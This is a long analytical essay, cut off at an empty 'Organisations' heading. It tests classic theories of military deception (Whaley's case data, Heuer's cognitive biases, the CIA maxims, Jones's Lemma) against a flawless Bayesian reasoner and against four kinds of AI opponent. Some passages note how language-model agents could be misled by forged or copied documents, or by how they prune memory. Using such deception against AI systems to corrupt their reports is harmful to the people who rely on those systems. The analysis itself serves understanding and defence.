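# Whether theories of human-targeted military deception apply to AI opponents

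## What do theories of military deception claim, and what do they rest on?

Military deception means deliberately causing an opponent to act on a false picture of the situation, to the deceiver's advantage. Commanders have used feints, dummy camps, forged papers and double agents since antiquity, but systematic theories of deception are recent, and much of the work that writers still cite dates from between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. The theorists took their cases from wars between people, above all the two world wars, and explained them largely by human psychology. Armed forces now also meet opponents who rely on artificial intelligence, and in some settings the target is itself a machine. This raises the question of which parts of the theory apply only to people and which apply to any reasoner that has to infer the truth from data an enemy can alter.

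In this literature, the target is the person, organisation or AI system that the deceiver wants to mislead. A channel is any route by which information reaches the target, such as a sensor, an agent's report or a file. A preconception is something the target believed before the deception began.

Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, describe deception as the outermost of three nested ideas. The innermost is cover, which means keeping a secret. Lying includes cover and adds a falsehood that draws attention away from the secret. Deception includes lying and adds the target's reaction, so a lie that nobody believes is not a deception. The researchers also separate three goals of deception: to shape the target's beliefs, to influence the target's actions through those beliefs, and to gain something from those actions. They would judge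 a deception by the gain, although people often call it a success once the target has believed it. The distinction is worth keeping because most of the historical data record surprise, which falls short of gain, and because a machine's actions are easier to observe than its beliefs, if it has any.

### Kinds of deception

Bell and Whaley (1982), in *Cheating and Deception*, divide deception into hiding the real and showing the false. Every deception does both. A crew that throws a net over a tank hides the tank and shows an empty wood. In an introduction to a later edition, Bell recalls that the two men worked out their scheme in 1979 and found that hardly anyone except magicians had examined the nature of deception.

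Each half has three methods, which Grant and Henderson summarise in *Evaluating Deception Theories for Applicability to Cyber Operations*. The table gives simple examples.

| Method | What the deceiver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Screens the object or blends it into its background | A net over a gun |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Wraps the object in the cues of something else | A frame that gives a tank the outline of a lorry |
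| Dazzling (hiding) | Breaks up the object's pattern of cues | Jagged paint that obscures a ship's course |
| Mimicking (showing) | Copies the cues of another object | A small unit that sends a division's radio traffic |
| Inventing (showing) | Makes a false object from scratch | A rubber tank |
| Decoying (showing) | Offers a more conspicuous rival object | A feint that draws reserves away from the real attack |

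Each method in the table alters cues, and none requires a human target. Anything that reads cues might therefore be fooled by these methods.

Daniel and Herbig instead classify deception by the state of mind it produces in the target. Ambiguity-increasing deception, which they call A-type, leaves the target unsure what to believe. The deceiver presents several false threats, each too plausible and serious to ignore, and the target either waits for better information or spreads his forces thinly. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allied plan Bodyguard created sham threats to Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. Hitler had to consider all of them, which contributed to his keeping troops in Norway and the Balkans that he could have used better in France.

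Misleading deception, or M-type, reduces ambiguity by making one wrong answer attractive. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), the first large comparative study of military deception, describes the ideal result as an enemy who is "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". The model case of M-type deception is Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Germany could not hide the build-up on the border, so it presented the troops as part of an exercise for the invasion of Britain. It also exploited Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come before any attack.

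Daniel and colleagues treat the two types, misdirection and confusion, as ends of a scale. Pure misdirection is rare because a prudent commander keeps some forces back for other possibilities. They place Fortitude South, the Allied effort to pass off Normandy as the prelude to a bigger landing at the Pas de Calais, about three quarters of the way towards full misdirection. The Germans kept powerful forces near Calais for six weeks after the landings, but they had also posted troops from Belgium to Cherbourg beforehand. A deception meant to mislead tends to shift towards confusion if the target resists it or delays choosing.

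Whaley uses simple arithmetic to explain the value of presenting a target with alternative objectives. A target who sees only one possible objective will guess it. His chance of guessing right falls to one half with two equally plausible objectives and to one third with three. Most of the benefit comes from the first added alternative. Going from three to nine options at least triples the work of planning, signalling and camouflage, but raises the chance of a wrong guess only from 67 to 89 per cent. Whaley calls deception a psychological notion, but this part of his theory does not depend on psychology, since it would also hold for a target who chose at random.

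### The maxims, and Heuer's explanation

By 1980 there was enough of this work for a digest. The CIA's report *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* (1980) gave planners ten rules, which in plain words run as follows:

1. It is easier to strengthen what the target already believes than to change it.
2. People conclude too much from a few cases and stop noticing what changes slowly or happens often, and a deceiver can use both habits.
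3. Surprise can concern place, time, strength, intention or style, so a deceiver who cannot hide one may still hide another.
4. Extra channels make a target harder to deceive, but the more of them the deceiver controls, the likelier the target is to believe the story.
5. Where possible, make the target sure of one falsehood rather than unsure of the truth.
6. Save valuable means of deception for the occasion on which they will pay most.
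7. Arrange the false signals in an order that keeps the wrong picture alive as long as possible.
8. Find out how the target is reacting, and adjust.
9. Watch for unwanted side effects, including effects on one's own side.
10. Plant false plans with great care, because a target distrusts a windfall.

Writers on deception call the rule about existing beliefs Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general. Grant and Henderson credit these principles to Maxim, Walsh, Daniel, Herbig and Whaley, and find that writers on computer deception often build on them. Only the rule about small samples and slow change explicitly describes a human weakness. The others are mostly advice about managing information, though several may implicitly depend on human weakness.

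Heuer (1981) gives the fullest psychological account in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, arguing from laboratory experiments that the way people process information gives the deceiver a clear advantage, as long as he reinforces what the target already thinks. Heuer attributes this to cognitive bias, which is mental error that is consistent, predictable in direction, and caused by how the mind works rather than by self-interest or ideology. Because targets interpret contradictory information to fit what they already believe, leaks and channels outside the deceiver's control do less harm than planners fear. In Heuer's most extreme example, British intelligence had turned several German agents during the Second World War and tried to discredit one of them to make the others look more credible. The Germans continued to believe he was loyal, however blatantly he behaved under British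 direction.

However, Heuer expects the same mental habits to protect the target when the deceiver can reach his goal only by changing the target's mind. He thought this situation was less common, since most deceivers choose to reinforce what the target already believes.

Heuer acknowledged that the experiments took place in laboratories, mostly in conditions unlike those of intelligence work, and that it is hard to show that a particular bias was the main cause of any historical blunder. He had discussed the findings with experienced analysts on training courses, who broadly agreed that such processes affected their work, and he had repeated several of the experiments informally in class. This offers some support, but the analysts' agreement is not strong evidence that these processes explain Barbarossa. Heuer turned to Whaley's cases for confirmation from real wars.

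### Whaley's cases

Whaley studied 168 battles from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. He found strategic surprise or deception (at the level of whole campaigns) in 68 cases and tactical examples in 47. In the other 53, the evidence pointed to neither surprise nor deception. Heuer reports that in the strategic cases, deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the attempts, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. The victim received some warning every time. Whaley also found ten occasions on which an attacker's detailed plans fell into enemy hands before the attack. The enemy accepted all five sets of plans that were fabricated and rejected four of the five real sets as fakes.

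By 1979 Whaley had enlarged the collection to 232 engagements in 20 wars, ending in 1973. One side used deception in 131 of them, and surprise followed in 123 of those.

| Deception and the enemy's preconceptions | Engagements | Surprise followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted them | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Did not fit them | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 131 | 123 | 94% |

These figures are the main quantitative support for Magruder's principle, and the difference between them is in the direction it predicts. But even the lower success rate, four in five, is high if mental habit protects a target whose mind the deceiver has to change, as the stronger version of the theory claims. Planners may have attempted such deceptions only when they had unusually good means of carrying them out, but we can't tell from the table.

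The comparison also depends on eight failures, four in each group. If two of the four failures in the smaller group had been successes, its success rate would have been 90 per cent and the gap would have shrunk by more than half.

Whaley warned against generalising from his 1969 collection. He picked the tactical battles and the battles without deception as examples, not at random. He meant the strategic cases to be a complete set for the wars he covered, but he covered only the wars for which he had the time and the documents. He wrote that one could only make an educated guess about anything outside the set. The enlarged collection grew from this base, and it is best to treat it as a convenience sample, made up of cases that happened to be within reach.

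Whaley's way of searching also biased his sample toward deceptions that worked. Only six of the case studies were already labeled as deception when they came to him. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is sensible for a historian of secret operations, but it is a poor way to measure how often deception works, because deceptions that led to surprise get a thorough search and deceptions that led to nothing do not. A false signal that the enemy never noticed may leave no trace in memoirs. Whaley also finished the work shortly before Britain and the United States began to open their wartime files on deception.

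A recent study suggests that collections of this kind overstate how common deception is. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and estimated that 30 to 53 per cent of operations involved deception, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80 per cent. This does not show how often deception succeeds, but it is the result one would expect if earlier authors had gathered the memorable cases.

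Whaley later wrote that he had never been comfortable with his crude measure of surprise, the outcome in the table, because both sides probably meet something unexpected in every battle and surprise is never total. Daniel and Herbig recommend testing whether the deceiver benefited, which surprise alone does not establish.

The maxims, Heuer's thesis and Whaley's figures come from a small circle of writers who drew on the same few wars, so they are not three separate lines of support. The volume by Daniel and colleagues, written for the CIA's research office, contains an essay by Heuer. Whaley helped write the maxims, and Heuer cites Whaley's cases as confirmation of the psychology. The writers may well all be right despite this overlap.

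### Bayes' rule, and why the figures cannot settle the cause

The most serious gap for the question of AI opponents is that Whaley's data don't measure why the target was fooled. A bias could produce the pattern in the table, but so could sound reasoning from false data, as a short calculation shows.

Bayes' rule is the part of probability theory that fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If one writes the probabilities as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

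posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a staff officer expects the enemy to land at either Calais or Normandy, and thinks Calais four times as likely. The prior odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. A report then arrives of a large camp near Dover, opposite Calais. The officer judges this report to be three times as likely if the enemy is bound for Calais as it would be if the enemy were bound for Normandy. The posterior odds are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, which raises the probability of Calais to about 92 per cent. If the camp is a decoy made of canvas and plywood, the officer now holds a false belief more firmly, despite having calculated correctly.

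An officer who had started with odds of 1 to 4 for Calais over Normandy would have ended at 3 to 4, still leaning towards Normandy. The same false camp therefore works better when it fits what the enemy already expects, even if the enemy is unbiased. We would expect a gap like the one between 96 and 81 per cent under either explanation. Both explanations also fit Whaley's ten captured plans. An enemy who rejects genuine plans may be clinging to a favourite theory, or may have reasoned correctly that armies seldom lose their real plans just before an attack.

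Telling the explanations apart requires knowing how probable the target thought each hypothesis was beforehand, how much the evidence should have changed those beliefs, and how much it did. Archives rarely record any of this. Which explanation is right affects whether a finding applies to machines. A structural finding holds for any reasoner who must infer from data an adversary can alter, so it should carry over. A human-dependent finding requires a human bias, an organisational interest or limited attention, so it carries over only if the machine has something equivalent. Experimenters may be able to tell the explanations apart in a machine, because they can give the same false report to two copies of one system, change only what each copy received beforehand, and compare the results.

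### Four kinds of AI opponent

The older definitions assume a human target. Grant and Henderson note that a standard modern textbook still describes the target as a person or group of people. They offer a broader definition meant to include non-human targets, and point out that such targets are already common in computer operations, where malicious software gets into a system by misleading another program. But when they explain how deception works, they list psychological processes such as attention, expectation and emotion, and they leave it to philosophers to decide whether software has such processes. Practical interest is growing. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, lists artificial intelligence among seven technologies that are changing military deception.

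"AI opponent" can mean at least four things, and a finding about one need not hold for another. One is an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, for instance by marking shapes in a satellite photograph as "tank" or "lorry". It usually processes each picture separately and does not model the enemy's plans, so the relevant deceptions are camouflage and dummies.

A game-playing system chooses moves against an adversary under fixed rules. In games with hidden information, such as poker, its training includes the opponent's bluffs, which makes it the AI system most like a commander who expects tricks.

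Language-model agents are systems that use a model trained on large amounts of text to read documents, operate software tools and carry out tasks over many steps. False documents, planted files and misleading reports can reach them much as they reach an intelligence analyst. Because the models learned from human writing, they may also have picked up human habits of judgment, but this is an open question.

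The last kind is a human staff that uses AI to sort images or summarise reports but leaves the decisions to officers. A deceiver can feed the machine something that it will pass on as fact, or he can leave the machine alone and deceive the officers who read its output, whose minds work the way Heuer described.

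## Which findings would hold against a flawless reasoner?

None of these opponents reasons perfectly, but suppose a target applied Bayes' rule without error to every report it received, forgot nothing, never tired and had no career to protect. A deception that would work even on this target can't depend on human weakness, so the finding behind it is structural.

The target reasons flawlessly, but it sees only what its channels deliver, and it has to judge how likely each report would be under each hypothesis. If its model of the world omits something that is happening, such as the enemy building camps out of canvas, statisticians call the model misspecified. Some targets also reason about what a clever enemy would choose to show them, which changes the problem, but this section starts with the simpler case.

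### Preconceptions and leaks

In the Calais example, a false camp with a likelihood ratio of 3 took the staff officer from 80 to about 92 per cent. Suppose instead that the enemy means to land at Calais and wants the officer to be just as sure of Normandy. The officer's odds for Normandy start at 1 to 4 and have to reach 12 to 1, so the false evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 48, sixteen times that of the camp. Three independent decoys as good as the camp would give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the deceiver would need four.

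The factor of sixteen is the square of the officer's prior odds, 4 to 1. If a target favours one hypothesis at odds of k to 1, raising the target's confidence in the rival to a given level takes evidence k² times as strong as raising confidence in the favourite to the same level. The factor is 2.25 for a target who starts out 60 per cent confident in the favourite, and 361 for one who starts at 95 per cent. Magruder's principle therefore holds for a flawless reasoner, and it matters more when the target's prior beliefs are more one-sided.

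Heuer lists anchoring as one reason it is easier to reinforce a belief than to change it. Anchoring means giving a first number or judgment more weight in later estimates than it deserves as evidence. The calculation above doesn't depend on anchoring. If anything, an anchored officer would gain less confidence from the false camp than an unbiased one, because anchoring makes people adjust their estimates too little, whether up or down. Heuer also suggests Bayesian analysis as a way for analysts to escape anchoring. That may well work, but a staff that took his advice in the Calais example would still reach the wrong answer, with 92 per cent confidence.

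Heuer's stronger claim, that leaks do such a deception little harm, does not follow from inference alone. Suppose that, after seeing the camp, the officer obtains a copy of an order that is twenty times as likely to exist if the landing is at Normandy. This divides the odds for Calais by 20, from 12 to 1 down to 0.6 to 1, or a probability of 37.5 per cent, so the officer now thinks Normandy more likely. The result would be the same if the leak came before the camp, because the sequence in which the odds are multiplied does not matter.

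The result does depend on how far the officer trusts the source. Suppose he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the source is sound. A sound source would certainly report Normandy if that were the plan, and would report it by mistake 5 per cent of the time if the plan were Calais, which gives the ratio of 20. A worthless source would report Normandy half the time whatever the plan. The chance of receiving the report is then

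- if the plan is Normandy: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90
- if the plan is Calais: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

The ratio is now about 6.4 instead of 20, and Calais stays ahead.

| What the officer has received | Odds, Calais to Normandy | Probability of Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The false camp | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| The camp, and a leak from a fully trusted source | 0.6 to 1 | 37.5% |
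| The camp, and the same leak from a source he trusts at 80% | 1.9 to 1 | 65% |

Even if a sound source could never make this mistake, the ratio would rise only to 9, because doubt about the source limits how much any single report from it can count as evidence. According to Heuer, people tend to either treat the source of such evidence as wholly reliable or reject it and disregard the report. An officer who did this would wrongly end at either 37.5 or 92 per cent.

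A leak also matters little to a target who was nearly certain beforehand. If the officer had started at 99.9 per cent for Calais, he would still be above 99 per cent after the camp and the fully trusted leak. A rational target could therefore disregard a leak either because he doubted the source or because his prior was very one-sided. Heuer's claim depends on a human bias only where the leak is credible and the target had real doubts. The Germans seem to have had such doubts before Normandy. According to Daniel and colleagues, Hitler and most of his generals were quite sure of Calais but kept considering other landing sites along the Channel. A commander in that position should have been open to a credible leak.

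### False alarms

Heuer describes a tactic based on the story of the boy who cried wolf. The deceiver provokes the enemy's watch office, which warns of attacks, into raising several false alarms. The officers then treat the next alert with more scepticism. Heuer attributes this to memory, because the recent false alarms come easily to mind and compete with the image of a real attack. But a flawless reasoner would also grow more sceptical after several false alarms.

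Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of attack each day. An alarm sounds before every attack, and also on 5 per cent of the days without one. Over 10,000 days there will be about 100 true alarms and 495 false ones, so the probability that an alarm means an attack is 100/595, or about 17 per cent. Now suppose the deceiver stages enough harmless activity to set off the alarm on half of the days without an attack. The alarm still sounds before all 100 attacks, but there are now 4,950 false alarms, and the probability falls to about 2 per cent. The likelihood ratio of an alarm has dropped from 20 to 2.

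Whether the target should ignore an alarm at 2 per cent also depends on how burdensome the precaution is. At 17 per cent, a precaution that would fully prevent the loss is worth taking if the loss is more than about six times the burden. At 2 per cent, the loss has to be about fifty times as great. Crying wolf should therefore work best against burdensome responses, such as moving reserves, and worst against easy ones.

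The British raid on Peenemünde, the German rocket research centre on the Baltic coast, shows how hard it is to tell sound discounting of warnings from complacency. On the night of 17 August 1943, the air raid sirens sounded there at half past eleven, local time. The history website Back to Normandy records that many people ignored them and expected another false warning, since Allied bombers flew over the region to attack cities further inland. The first bombers struck 47 minutes later. Bombers flying to other targets were enough to make the sirens uninformative, and people were right to think that any one alarm probably did not concern them. However, walking to the shelter is a minor inconvenience compared with death, so even a small probability of attack might have justified it. To decide between the two explanations, one would need to know how many earlier alarms there had been and what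 people did each time.

Defenders can also do this to themselves. Jones, a physicist who built up Britain's scientific intelligence during the Second World War, warned in *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, that intelligence officers who sound the alarm too early risk crying wolf.

Heuer raises a related problem with Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. In each case there were specific signs of an attack, but the victim relied on its general assumptions instead. Ben-Zvi concluded that such signs deserve more weight. Heuer objects that Ben-Zvi did not consider the occasions when a government rightly dismissed alarming signs as manoeuvres or bluff. Without those cases, one can't calculate a likelihood ratio, because nobody knows how often the same signs appear when no attack follows.

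A deceiver's own channels lose their value much as an alarm does. Paul Moose, who contributed a mathematical essay to the volume by Daniel and colleagues, estimates how often a deceiver can lie through one channel without giving himself away. Suppose the channel garbles a fraction q of its messages and transmits the rest, p = 1 − q, correctly. Lies can pass for ordinary error as long as they make up less than q of the traffic. Only a fraction p of the lies arrive intact, so the deceiver can deliver at most p × q lies per message. This limit peaks at one lie per four messages, when the channel garbles half of what it carries.

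Against a flawless reasoner, that maximum is useless. If an error turns a yes into a no, a report from the channel has a likelihood ratio of p/q. When the channel is wrong half the time, the ratio is 1 and the target would ignore the report. A channel that is right 90 per cent of the time allows only nine delivered lies in a hundred messages, but each would have a ratio of 9. A deceiver therefore has to choose between many lies that the target ignores and a few that it treats as evidence. The maxim about saving valuable means of deception for the best occasion follows from this trade-off, without any appeal to psychology.

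### Decoys and missing evidence

On the night of the Peenemünde raid, the Royal Air Force also sent eight fast, light Mosquito bombers to Berlin. They dropped the kind of marker flares that normally opened a heavy raid, to draw the German night fighters away from the coast. According to Memorial Flight Club's *The Peenemunde Raid*, the diversion worked for the first two waves of heavy bombers but not for the last. The British lost 40 bombers that night, mostly from the last wave.

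The flares were good evidence that aircraft were over Berlin, but the German controllers could not tell from them whether a heavy force was following, because a few Mosquitoes staging a feint would drop much the same flares as the vanguard of a real attack. A signal that is equally likely under two hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds between them. This is true for any reasoner, however intelligent it is and however long it studies the signal. The controllers needed a different kind of evidence, which they got when no heavy bombers arrived.

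A decoy's quality depends on the instrument observing it. William Reese, also in the volume by Daniel and colleagues, imagines an army, Green, that can advance through either of two valleys. Its enemy, Purple, can stop the advance only by concentrating its forces in the right one. Green puts dummy tanks in the eastern valley, hides its real tanks in the western one, and waits for Purple to photograph both. The dummies may look perfect in an ordinary photograph, but Purple might also study the tracks on the ground, use infrared film or carry a detector for running engines. The same dummy could have a ratio of 1 in one channel and be immediately recognizable as a fake in another.

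If a picture contains no difference between a decoy and a real target, neither a human photo interpreter nor an image classifier can find one. But a classifier could pick up a difference too faint for a person to notice. "Indistinguishable" therefore has to mean indistinguishable in the data, and a decoy that has fooled people may not meet that standard.

Most decoys are imperfect, and they are useful because the evidence they provide seems stronger than it is. In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) attribute much of people's vulnerability to analysts asking how well the evidence fits their hypothesis but forgetting to ask how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. In one of their examples, analysts detect krypton gas in a country and conclude that it is enriching uranium, because they know the gas is a by-product of enrichment. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines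 for leaks, and a government might release some to frighten its neighbours.

Suppose analysts would detect krypton in 90 per cent of countries that enrich uranium and in 60 per cent of those that do not, a ratio of only 1.5. If they had thought enrichment 10 per cent likely, detecting krypton should raise their estimate to about 14 per cent. Someone who looked only at the 90 per cent would be far more alarmed. A flawless reasoner would not make this mistake, so a deceiver could not gain much by faking signs that are common anyway.

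Stech and Elsässer built a program that calculates this ratio for each event an observer might see. It sorts the events into those a deceiver must hide, those with no value as evidence, and those he might usefully fake. The list often includes events whose absence is informative.

Unlike a flawless reasoner, people tend to overlook missing evidence. Heuer therefore advises deceivers that errors of omission are less serious than errors of commission. In one experiment he describes, researchers gave people a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, but left parts out of some copies. The people who received those copies failed to notice gaps that should have been easy to see.

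A Bayesian target would treat missing signs as evidence. Suppose that the false camp near Dover has tents but no radio operators. If the invasion were bound for Calais, there would be only a 10 per cent chance of hearing no radio traffic from the camp. If it were bound for Normandy, the chance might be 80 per cent. Silence is then eight times as likely if the target is Normandy, and the officer's confidence in Calais falls from 92 to 60 per cent. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, likewise found that methods for detecting deception perform better when they include negative evidence as well as positive. Heuer's advice about omissions belongs with the human-dependent findings, because a deceiver facing a flawless reasoner has to supply everything that the target would expect to see.

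### Independent channels and hidden sources

This becomes harder with every channel the target has. Writers on deception call this maxim Jones's Lemma, after the same R. V. Jones. He described an intelligence service as opening as many channels as it can, hoping that the opponent will fail to block some of them. The opponent tries to send false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many channels as possible. Jones therefore advised intelligence services to add channels and make each one more sophisticated, so that a false signal might fail to match a real one in its details.

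The advantage of extra channels does not come from human psychology. If each channel outside the deceiver's control has an independent 20 per cent chance of picking up a serious leak, the chance that at least one of n channels does so is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20 per cent for one channel, 49 per cent for three, 67 per cent for five and 89 per cent for ten. Weak evidence adds up as well. Four honest and independent reports, each with a ratio of only 2 in favour of Normandy, have a combined ratio of 16, which would lower the officer's probability for Calais from 92 per cent to 43 per cent.

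The telephone hoax, which Jones used as his simplest example of deception, is at the other extreme. Reese explains that it is easy because the victim has only one channel of information and the hoaxer controls everything that comes through it. If the target has other channels, the deceiver has to control them too or make his story fit what they reveal. He can't do either for a channel he doesn't suspect exists, and in the worst case the target learns the whole plan through it and has a chance to turn the deception against him.

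The other half of the lemma, that a target is more likely to believe a story that arrives through many controlled channels, also has a structural basis, but only if the target misjudges how the channels are related. Suppose the officer receives five reports that the landing will be at Calais, each with a ratio of 2. If the reports are independent, their combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, which raises his prior odds of 4 to 1 to 128 to 1, or more than 99 per cent. If one person wrote all five, the first report still has a ratio of 2, but the other four are copies that would agree with it whether it was true or false, so each has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is then only 2, and the officer's odds should be 8 to 1, or 89 per cent.

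The British did something like this on a large scale. Masterman, an Oxford academic who wrote a secret report on the operation at the end of the war, claimed that through captured agents "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". German officers received reports from what seemed to be separate agents, but British intelligence devised their contents. A German analyst who treated the reports as independent evidence might have reasoned perfectly apart from that one false assumption.

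A flawless reasoner can protect itself well even if it only suspects that the reports share a source. Suppose that each report had a 60 per cent chance of arriving if the landing was to be at Calais and a 30 per cent chance if it was not, which again gives a ratio of 2. The table shows the value of five agreeing reports for different degrees of suspicion.

| Chance, judged beforehand, that one source lies behind all five | Combined likelihood ratio |
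|---|---|
| 0% | 32 |
| 1% | about 15 |
| 10% | about 4 |
| 100% | 2 |

A 10 per cent suspicion that the reports were copied removes most of their weight as evidence. Five independent reports would rarely all agree on something false, whereas five copies always agree, so agreement is a reason to suspect copying. The exact figures depend on the assumed 60 and 30 per cent, but the drop is steep because of this difference. Double counting is therefore a structural weakness only in targets whose model ignores the possibility of a shared source. A software agent that reads five documents copied from one forgery could make the same mistake as the German analyst, even without any human bias.

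Stech and Elsässer use patterns across channels to distinguish an isolated fault from a coordinated deception. A single report may look the same in both cases. An agent might invent a story because he wants more money or because the enemy controls him, and a camera might miss a target because of fog or a smoke screen. Isolated faults are unlikely to line up across different sensors and over time, while a coordinated deception should be highly consistent. Following Jones, they also look at how much the data vary, since faked observations may have a normal average but vary too little or in the wrong direction.

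In practice, a commander may have trouble finding out where his reports came from. Jones pointed out that every channel is a chain of people who process information and pass it on, and that those near the end tend to treat the previous link as the source. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, a message went from radio operators to cryptographers, then to experts who corrected errors, then to editors who combined it with other information, and finally to Jones.

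Jones described one occasion when an ally insisted on checking the underlying evidence. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff doubted the British evidence about the V-1 flying bomb and thought Germany might have planted it to divert effort from the preparations for Normandy. They agreed to help only if someone they chose could see all the details behind the British assessment. They sent H. P. Robertson, a professor of applied mathematics at Princeton, and Jones recalled that the evidence convinced Robertson within an hour.

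## Which findings depend on human minds, organisations and limited attention?

Robertson could judge all the evidence for the V-1 at one sitting, but intelligence analysts seldom work that way. Heuer describes them following ambiguous situations as information arrives in pieces, under pressure to judge early. In these conditions people make errors that a flawless reasoner would avoid, and a deceiver can exploit those errors. The cause of such an error may also be present in a machine that has nothing like a human mind.

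### Errors of judgment

Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Bayes' rule treats the prior and the likelihood ratio separately, so the staff officer's belief in Calais should count once, in his prior odds of 4 to 1. If that belief also affects how he interprets the reports, he counts it again with each one. If he receives four independent reports, each twice as likely if the landing is at Normandy as if it is at Calais, his odds should shift from 4 to 1 for Calais to 4 to 1 against, a 20 per cent probability of Calais. If he dismisses each report as ambiguous, he stays at 80 per cent.

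The laboratory evidence for this bias is mixed. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, describes an experiment in which Bruner and Postman showed people playing cards, some with the wrong colour for their suit. People recognised the normal cards more quickly, and sometimes took the odd ones for normal at first. A flawless reasoner would also want more evidence before accepting a card that hardly ever occurs, so this alone doesn't show an error. Heuer cites an experiment by Bruner and Potter, who found that people who had first seen a blurred picture had trouble recognising it even after it became clearer. This is stronger evidence, because seeing an extra picture, however blurred, should not on average harm a flawless reasoner. A machine would share this weakness if it settled on an interpretation early and read later data in the light of it.

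If he fully trusted the leak, the officer should have lowered his probability for Calais from 92 to 37.5 per cent. If anchoring stops him halfway, he ends at 65 per cent and probably leaves his reserves where they are. But 65 per cent is also the right answer for an officer who trusts the source at 80 per cent, so we can't tell from the estimate alone whether he is biased. An AI system would be open to anchoring if it formed estimates by adjusting the first number it received and stopped adjusting too soon.

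Heuer also writes that people trust a few consistent reports more than a larger body of evidence with some contradictions. Suppose each independent report doubles the odds of the landing place it names. Three reports that all name Calais multiply its odds by 8. Twenty reports, of which fourteen name Calais and six name Normandy, multiply them by 2⁸, or 256, although many people would feel surer with the three. A deceiver can therefore mislead a target with little evidence, as long as he keeps credible contradictions away from it. A machine would have the same weakness only if it treated agreement among reports as strong evidence regardless of how many there were.

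People also hold on to conclusions after the evidence for them has been discredited. In an experiment that Heuer describes, Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and told them at random that they were doing well or badly. After the researchers admitted that this feedback was made up, the participants still kept their impressions of their own ability, and observers kept their impressions of the participants' ability. Heuer tentatively suggests that people think up causes to explain the evidence, and that these causes still seem plausible after the evidence is discredited. He infers that a double agent's reports may keep influencing an intelligence service even after it learns that the enemy controls him.

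If the officer discovers that the camp near Dover is made of canvas, he should at least remove its factor of 3, which lowers the odds from 12 to 1 back to 4 to 1. He may need to lower them further, because an enemy who is really bound for Calais has little reason to advertise it. A software agent could fail to make this correction for reasons that don't involve human psychology. If it reads a forged report, writes "landing expected at Calais" in its notes and discards the report, it will not correct the notes after a later warning about the forgery unless it also recorded where the conclusion came from.

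Heuer advises deceivers who have to change a target's mind to open with strong, obvious evidence that forces the target to take the new idea seriously, then follow it quickly with supporting reports. He thinks it a mistake to start with small hints and save the dramatic evidence for last, because targets may miss, forget or misread hints that don't fit what they already believe.

The order of the reports would not change a flawless reasoner's conclusion. Suppose the deceiver has one strong report that favours Normandy by 8 to 1 and three weak ones that each favour it by 1.5 to 1. Together they favour it by 27 to 1, which moves the officer from 4 to 1 against Normandy to almost 7 to 1 in favour, or 87 per cent. Now suppose the officer discards any weak report that contradicts his current view. If the strong report comes first, it moves him to 2 to 1 in favour, so he accepts the weak ones and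 still reaches 87 per cent. If the weak ones come first, he discards them all, and the strong report then brings him only to 67 per cent.

Heuer's advice therefore assumes a target who judges each report on arrival and never goes back to the ones he rejected. An AI agent that deleted old messages whenever its memory filled up would instead give most weight to the latest ones, so a deceiver should do the opposite.

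### The agent the Germans would not doubt

Masterman's *The Double-Cross System* details Heuer's most extreme example, a double agent whom the British tried to discredit. Scruffy, as he was code-named, was a Belgian seaman who arrived in September 1941 with good secret ink and an address in Lisbon to write to. Hoping to look inept at running double agents, the British pretended he was serving on a coasting vessel, had one of their own people impersonate him, and made his reports obviously bogus. The Germans seemed to notice nothing, so the British dropped the case.

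Most of the reasons Masterman gives for German credulity have little to do with perception. Any officer of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, could start and run an agent, and his prestige and probably his income depended on that agent's reputation. When Berlin doubted an agent, the officer who ran him was always his chief defender. Postwar information supported the British suspicion that some officers had deliberately ignored signs of disloyalty because they preferred disloyal agents to none. Officers often forwarded reports without examining them closely, and headquarters was therefore unlikely to spot contradictions. An officer who had begun to suspect an agent might also be posted to Russia or lose his files in an air raid.

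It could also be reasonable for the Germans to go on trusting an agent after a false report. The British repeatedly used agents to suggest that an invasion of Norway was coming, and expected to lose the agents when no invasion came. But the agent might have exaggerated, Britain might have abandoned the plan, or dummy landing craft might have fooled him too. If he had reported well for years, any of these was more likely than treachery. This explanation doesn't fit Scruffy, who had only just started and had no such record.

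German trust also had limits. In October 1941 the Germans broke off wireless contact with two Norwegian agents, Mutt and Jeff, for more than a month, probably because they no longer trusted them. They resumed contact after the British staged a small act of sabotage at a food store. The Scruffy affair could be a case of confirmation bias, self-interest or careless reading, and we can't tell which from British records. An AI opponent would behave like the Abwehr's officers if its designers or operators rewarded it for keeping its sources active, honest or not.

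### Organisations

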